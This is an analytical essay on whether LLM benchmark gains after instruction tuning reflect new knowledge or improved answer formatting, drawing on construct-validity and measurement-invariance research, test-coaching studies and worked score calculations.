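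The improvement hardly extended beyond writing instructions. Across three models, training on all topics raised scores on the how-to test by 10 to 13 points, but the average change on 12 other benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and logic, was between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The main exception was OLMo 3 7B Think, which gained 5.1 points on MMLU-Pro but only 0.9 on GPQA. If the how-to training had taught it science, both scores should have risen noticeably. The MMLU-Pro gain could at least as plausibly come from a change in how the model answered the questions as from new scientific knowledge.

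Training on mathematics can be just as narrow. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, neither imitation nor reinforcement learning on mathematics raised average scores in other subjects. Learning a general answer format should have raised them. But a narrow gain doesn't prove that a model has learned the subject, because mathematics and programming benchmarks often have their own answer formats, and the model may have learned only the format.

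### Lists of facts after instruction tuning

The experiments above control the training data, but developers rarely disclose theirs. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) compared base models with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Its questions have no answer options and require a list of facts, such as which Bruno Mars songs received a particular award nomination. A program matches each item in the model's list to one in the reference list, a language model grades the pairs, and the score is an F1 that penalises both missing and invented items. The base models were given five solved examples, and the instruction-tuned models were given none.

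| Model | Answer score, base | Answer score, instruction-tuned | Fully correct format, base (%) | Fully correct format, instruction-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1 | 16.0 | 43.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.9 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 8.6 | 13.4 | 42.5 | 49.8 |

The answer scores rose by more than half. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran call the improvement in format marginal, based on a separate format score that rose by 6.1 points for the smaller Qwen model and fell by 0.3 for the larger one. But the share of replies with fully correct formatting rose by 7 to 18 points. Formatting also affects the answer score, because the program must find the items in a reply before it can score them.

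If the answer scores had risen only in proportion to the share of correctly formatted replies, they would have reached 11.2 for Gemma, 7.2 for the smaller Qwen model and 10.1 for the larger one. By this rough calculation, better formatting would account for about two thirds of the smaller Qwen model's gain and a third of each of the other two models' gains. These shares are probably too high, since an imperfectly formatted list can still earn credit. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better answers for at least two of the models.

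Instruction tuning may not have taught the models new facts. Letting the instruction-tuned Gemma model think before answering raised its score from 16.0 to 18.7 without changing its weights, so its earlier answers had left out some facts stored in those weights. Given the relevant Wikipedia page, it scored 80.5, so it could write such lists well once it had the facts. Instruction tuning may have improved its recall, as reinforcement learning did in Yang and colleagues' experiments, or the developers' data may have included some of the answers.

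### How much the training data could teach

How much knowledge post-training can add depends partly on how much information its data contains. Each choice between two replies in RLHF carries at most one bit, so 100,000 choices carry at most 12.5 kilobytes. That is plenty to teach an answer format, but far less than a textbook contains. Preferences can still teach a fact if the model happens to write the right answer and people recognise it as right, but only a small number of facts can be taught this way.

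*Becoming self-instruct* (AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues, 2023) notes that public instruction datasets already ranged from 1,000 examples to over 800,000. At 100 words per reply, 800,000 examples would contain 80 million words. The researchers trained two LLaMA models on about 410,000 examples and used a classifier to check whether each reply answered the instruction or just continued its text. The share of real answers levelled off after about 8,000 examples, or 2% of the data. The content of the replies kept changing, and the models became less likely to state personal preferences on questions such as whether cats are better than dogs.

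Results from a small preference dataset are therefore weak evidence about post-training that includes hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, especially if a stronger model wrote them. Even large-scale post-training may raise scores less than the stage before it. In *How2Everything*, post-training raised the how-to scores of four OLMo models with 7 or 32 billion parameters by about 5 points each. A final stage of pretraining on selected data had already raised those scores by 3 to 18 points.

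## Arguments over whether answer formatting belongs to the ability tested

Even when researchers know that most of a score gain came from putting answers where a program can find them, they can disagree about whether the gain should count. Some argue that a knowledge test shouldn't reward formatting, so the gain is a measurement error. Others reply that an answer nobody can find is useless, so stating it clearly is part of the ability. Messick's account of test preparation suggests that the error was in the base model's score and that training made the score more accurate. Which view is right depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

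### Formatting as an irrelevant demand

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) advises benchmark designers to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". If a test of legal knowledge also requires answers in an exact format, a model may lose marks because it doesn't know the law or because it didn't follow the formatting instruction.

Developmental psychologists face a similar problem with young children, who may fail a test of a concept because the task is difficult in other ways. Hu and Frank (2024) report a similar effect in language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. In four areas, including analogies and grammar, models scored lower when the evaluation method added more of these other difficulties. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data, so a demanding format can exaggerate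 the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) propose that an irrelevant demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability in question. In one method, Hu and Frank ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, and tell it to reply with 1 or 2. In another, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences, which often produces better results. Judging sentences on request is a different skill from tracking grammar. By the same reasoning, writing "B" in a box to answer a history question is a different skill from knowing who won the battle.

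Other demands are harder to classify. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles involving analogies between strings of letters. Researchers found that models could match average people on these puzzles. Critics shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The researchers replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a programming tool. More scores alone can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether counting is part of the ability.

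Writing out working before an answer is another hard case. It may make the answer easier to find, but it also lets a model solve problems it can't solve in one step, so it is more than formatting.

### Formatting as part of usefulness

Software often processes a model's reply automatically, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that a reply in the wrong format may cause the next program to fail. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), for example, the prompt asked models to label their results "answers", but they often used another label, such as "result" or "data". When models handled one paper at a time, 65% of the replies from a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters were broken, compared with 42% for one with 122 billion. Gemma 4 31B always used the required format.

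Compliance with the required format was unrelated to the overall quality of the evidence that the models extracted. Formatting can therefore matter a lot to a user and still be a separate skill. The researchers also repaired many broken replies automatically before scoring them, and where such repairs are easy, a formatting failure does the user little harm.

Users need a model that follows the format they request, but a benchmark gain may come from a fixed habit of using one format. In Lyu's study, format accounted for most of the gain whether or not the prompt asked for an answer box. Chang, Zhang and Wu found that training with boxed answers usually made a model worse at using another format on request. A test that accepts only boxes could therefore show a large gain while the model gets worse at following format requests. An evaluator who wants to give credit for formatting should request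 several formats and score compliance separately.

### Correcting the earlier score

Someone who accepts Messick's argument can agree that formatting isn't knowledge and still trust the higher score, but only if training removed the formatting difficulty without adding an unfair advantage. If the model also learned to spot the right option from its wording, its new score could overstate its knowledge.

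Testing a base model and an aligned model in the same way doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the program that extracts their answers may work well on the aligned model and badly on the base model. Different prompts may be fairer, provided that each measures its model accurately. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems' resistance to attacks, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

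Psychologists use the term *measurement invariance* for the condition that a test works equally well for different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where X is the score, ξ is the trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. People with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

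The earlier formula for accuracy shows how formatting breaks this condition. On a four-option test,

accuracy = 0.25r + 0.75rk,

where k is the share of known items and r the share of readable replies. If r is 1, accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75k. If r is 0.75, it is about 0.19 + 0.56k. Both the starting level and the slope are lower, so no fixed correction will make the scores comparable. Making every reply readable adds 10 points for a model that knows 20% of the items, but 23 points for one that knows 90%.

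### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

Disputes like these are easier to resolve when researchers state what they are trying to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this approach from the social sciences to computing. They distinguish a construct, the thing researchers want to measure, from its *operationalisation*, the procedure that turns it into numbers. Even measuring height requires deciding whether to include shoes. Shoes aren't part of a person's height, but they may matter to someone designing a workspace. Similarly, formatting isn't part of what a model knows, but it may matter to someone who uses its answers.

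A poor measure is especially misleading when it affects groups differently. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that used patients' expected costs to decide who needed extra care. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs differed greatly from those of white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Costs reflected both need and access to care, much as benchmark accuracy reflects both a model's knowledge and the legibility of its answers.

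Jacobs and Wallach also warn against checking a new measure against others that nobody has properly validated. Two benchmarks that require option letters may give similar results because both reward the ability to match letters to answers.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI researchers often design tests for a broad concept without first defining it precisely. For a legal benchmark, a precise definition would state whether a model must produce the right answer unaided or only recognise it in a list.

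Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark designers handle such questions. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 benchmarks that met the criteria. Only 53.4% of the reviewed papers gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required structured formats, such as JSON, for at least some answers. Formatting probably affects many more, because 40.0% used multiple-choice questions and 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately, allowing retries and checking extractors for errors and bias. Their figures are approximate, since two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The search also missed benchmarks that companies had released without publishing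 at these conferences.

The difficulty of an answer format depends on the model, so designers can't judge it just by reading the test. Bean and colleagues describe the answer format of GSM8K, a set of math word problems, as simple, but a strict extractor rejected most of the correct answers from the small Qwen model that Chang, Zhang and Wu tested.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start with the claim that someone wants a benchmark score to support. A high score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, is fairly direct evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of that kind. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer scientific questions in general, and weaker still that it has a general ability to reason. Broader claims need more support, such as results in other question formats or a correlation with real graduate exams.

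In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) objects that approaches based on justifying inferences help too little in defining the construct. He prefers to define a construct by its expected relations to others, an idea Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955. For example, reasoning should be related to working memory but not to emotional intelligence. Similarly, legal knowledge should raise scores on legal questions with and without answer options, but not on a test of copying letters into boxes.

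Freiesleben acknowledges that if such a prediction fails, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. His objection applies only partly to Salaudeen and colleagues, who also recommend mapping these relations but note that AI researchers still lack an explicit map.

These approaches mostly address what a single score means. Koretz and colleagues argue that traditional methods for validating scores are inadequate for validating gains. A benchmark could rank finished assistants accurately and still exaggerate how much each had improved since pretraining.

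### Four claims that need different comparisons

The table applies this approach to four claims that people might make from scores before and after alignment training.

| Claim | What counts | What is irrelevant | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows more | Facts it can supply or recognise | Option labels, answer boxes and clues in the wording | Both models after equal preparation, with and without answer options |
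| Alignment training costs no ability | Every ability the base model had | Wordiness, unfamiliar prompts and refusals that another prompt avoids | Both models at their best, skill by skill |
| The model is more useful as deployed | Success at users' tasks, including any format they request | Formats that users don't request | The released product and the alternative that users have |
| The base model lacked the ability | What it could do in favourable conditions | Failures caused by the prompt or the extractor | The base model with and without a stated amount of help |

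In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer a method that could help separate new knowledge from gains from better answer formatting. They rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, including five for different areas of knowledge, and estimated models' abilities on the same scales.

If post-training added knowledge, scores should rise mainly on questions that require a lot of it, whereas a gain from better answer formatting should also appear on questions that require almost none. Zhou and colleagues also rate three other features that can make a question harder: how unusual it is, how much material it combines and how hard the answer is to guess. None of these covers the required answer format, so researchers would still have to test that separately.

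A higher benchmark score after alignment training can't rule out a loss of ability, because better formatting can hide it. The earlier base model could answer 60% of the items without guessing but scored 52.5% because a quarter of its replies were unreadable. If training makes every reply readable but reduces the share it can answer without guessing to 50%, its score still rises by 10 points, to 62.5%.

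Researchers who want to show that there was no loss also need enough questions to detect one. If two models with similar scores differ in whether they are right on a share d of n questions, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is roughly

1.96 × √(d/n).

If one of two models is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 6 percentage points on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, but only 0.7 points on all 15,908 in MMLU. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) argues from statistical evidence that total scores can mix measures of different things. Even with a large test, then, a claim about every ability requires separate results for recall, reading, translation and other skills.

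A refusal that disappears when someone rewords the question doesn't count as lost ability, but it still makes the model less useful to the person who asked. To show that a model is more useful, researchers should therefore test it as people use it. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. A multiple-choice score could still be informative if it predicted success at such tasks, even without agreement on what the test measures. Researchers would need to check that scores predict success and that a gain on the test predicts a gain on the tasks.

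Formatting also matters more in some uses than in others. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), experts in life cycle assessment, the study of products' environmental impact, rated models' replies. Average ratings for following the requested format ranged from 67% to 94%, and one large commercial model failed to give the option letter when asked. The paper points out that an error a person barely notices can matter much more in other applications.

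The claim that a base model lacked an ability is easier to disprove than to prove, because a better prompt might always exist. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, but without limits on those conditions, someone could blame any failure on a poor prompt. Researchers should therefore state how much help they gave the model, and that help must be too limited to teach the ability itself. This is hard to guarantee when the preparation includes 600,000 worked mathematics problems.

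In Wang and Heckel's study, a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning far outscored its base model in mathematics, but most of the gap disappeared after both received the same new preparation. The original gap suggests that the trained model was far more useful without further preparation, but the smaller gap afterward makes it much harder to argue that the base model had no mathematical ability.

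### How far the comparison with coached students holds

A student taking an exam knows the task is to answer the questions and usually wants to do well, but a base model is more like a student who finds a page of questions and doesn't know that anyone wants answers.

Comparisons between models and people can be misleading for this reason. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people handled complicated nested sentences better than language models did. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models were given no examples. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

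Researchers can also run experiments on models that they couldn't run on students. They can copy a model, train only one copy and test both under many conditions. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can reorder the answer options for the same model or give several models the same extra training. A coached student can't go back to being uncoached, and may remember questions from an earlier test. Experiments on copies also avoid the self-selection that complicates surveys of SAT coaching. Comparisons between different companies' models don't avoid it, because the companies chose how to train them.

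Format effects can also be much larger in models than in people. Practice during the old GRE raised scores on its most practice-sensitive question type by about six percentage points. In Chang, Zhang and Wu's experiment, the small Qwen model gained 64 points under the strict extractor and fewer than five under the lenient one. That is an extreme case. An extractor can produce almost any format effect, since one that finds no answers gives every model zero. A student who wrote every answer outside the marked spaces could also score zero, but instructions and practice sheets make this rare.

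Exam designers can check how a test works in the population it is meant for. Sühr and colleagues argue that AI researchers can't assume a benchmark measures the same thing even from one language model to another, because developers fine-tune them on different data. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law but only 303 on chemistry, so a 10-point gain in law raises the overall average almost six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. A developer could raise the average by concentrating on law, as a teacher can raise scores by concentrating on the topics a state test emphasises.

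Sühr and colleagues oppose treating benchmark scores as measurements of human traits such as intelligence, but accept them as a way to compare models. Their objection therefore doesn't rule out ideas from research on test coaching, such as checking whether a gain appears on a second test. Freiesleben is more willing to begin with theories of human abilities, partly because people understand words like "reasoning" in their human sense, but he expects that researchers may need to revise those theories for language models.

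Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as the test-taker when a language model is tested. Some treat a model as an individual, while others treat its varied replies as a population or use prompts to create different personas. For a claim about knowledge gained in training, it makes sense to treat the weights as the test-taker and the prompt as part of the test conditions. For a claim about usefulness, the test-taker is the whole product, including its standard instructions and any software that repairs its replies. A company could then improve the product's formatting without changing the model's weights.
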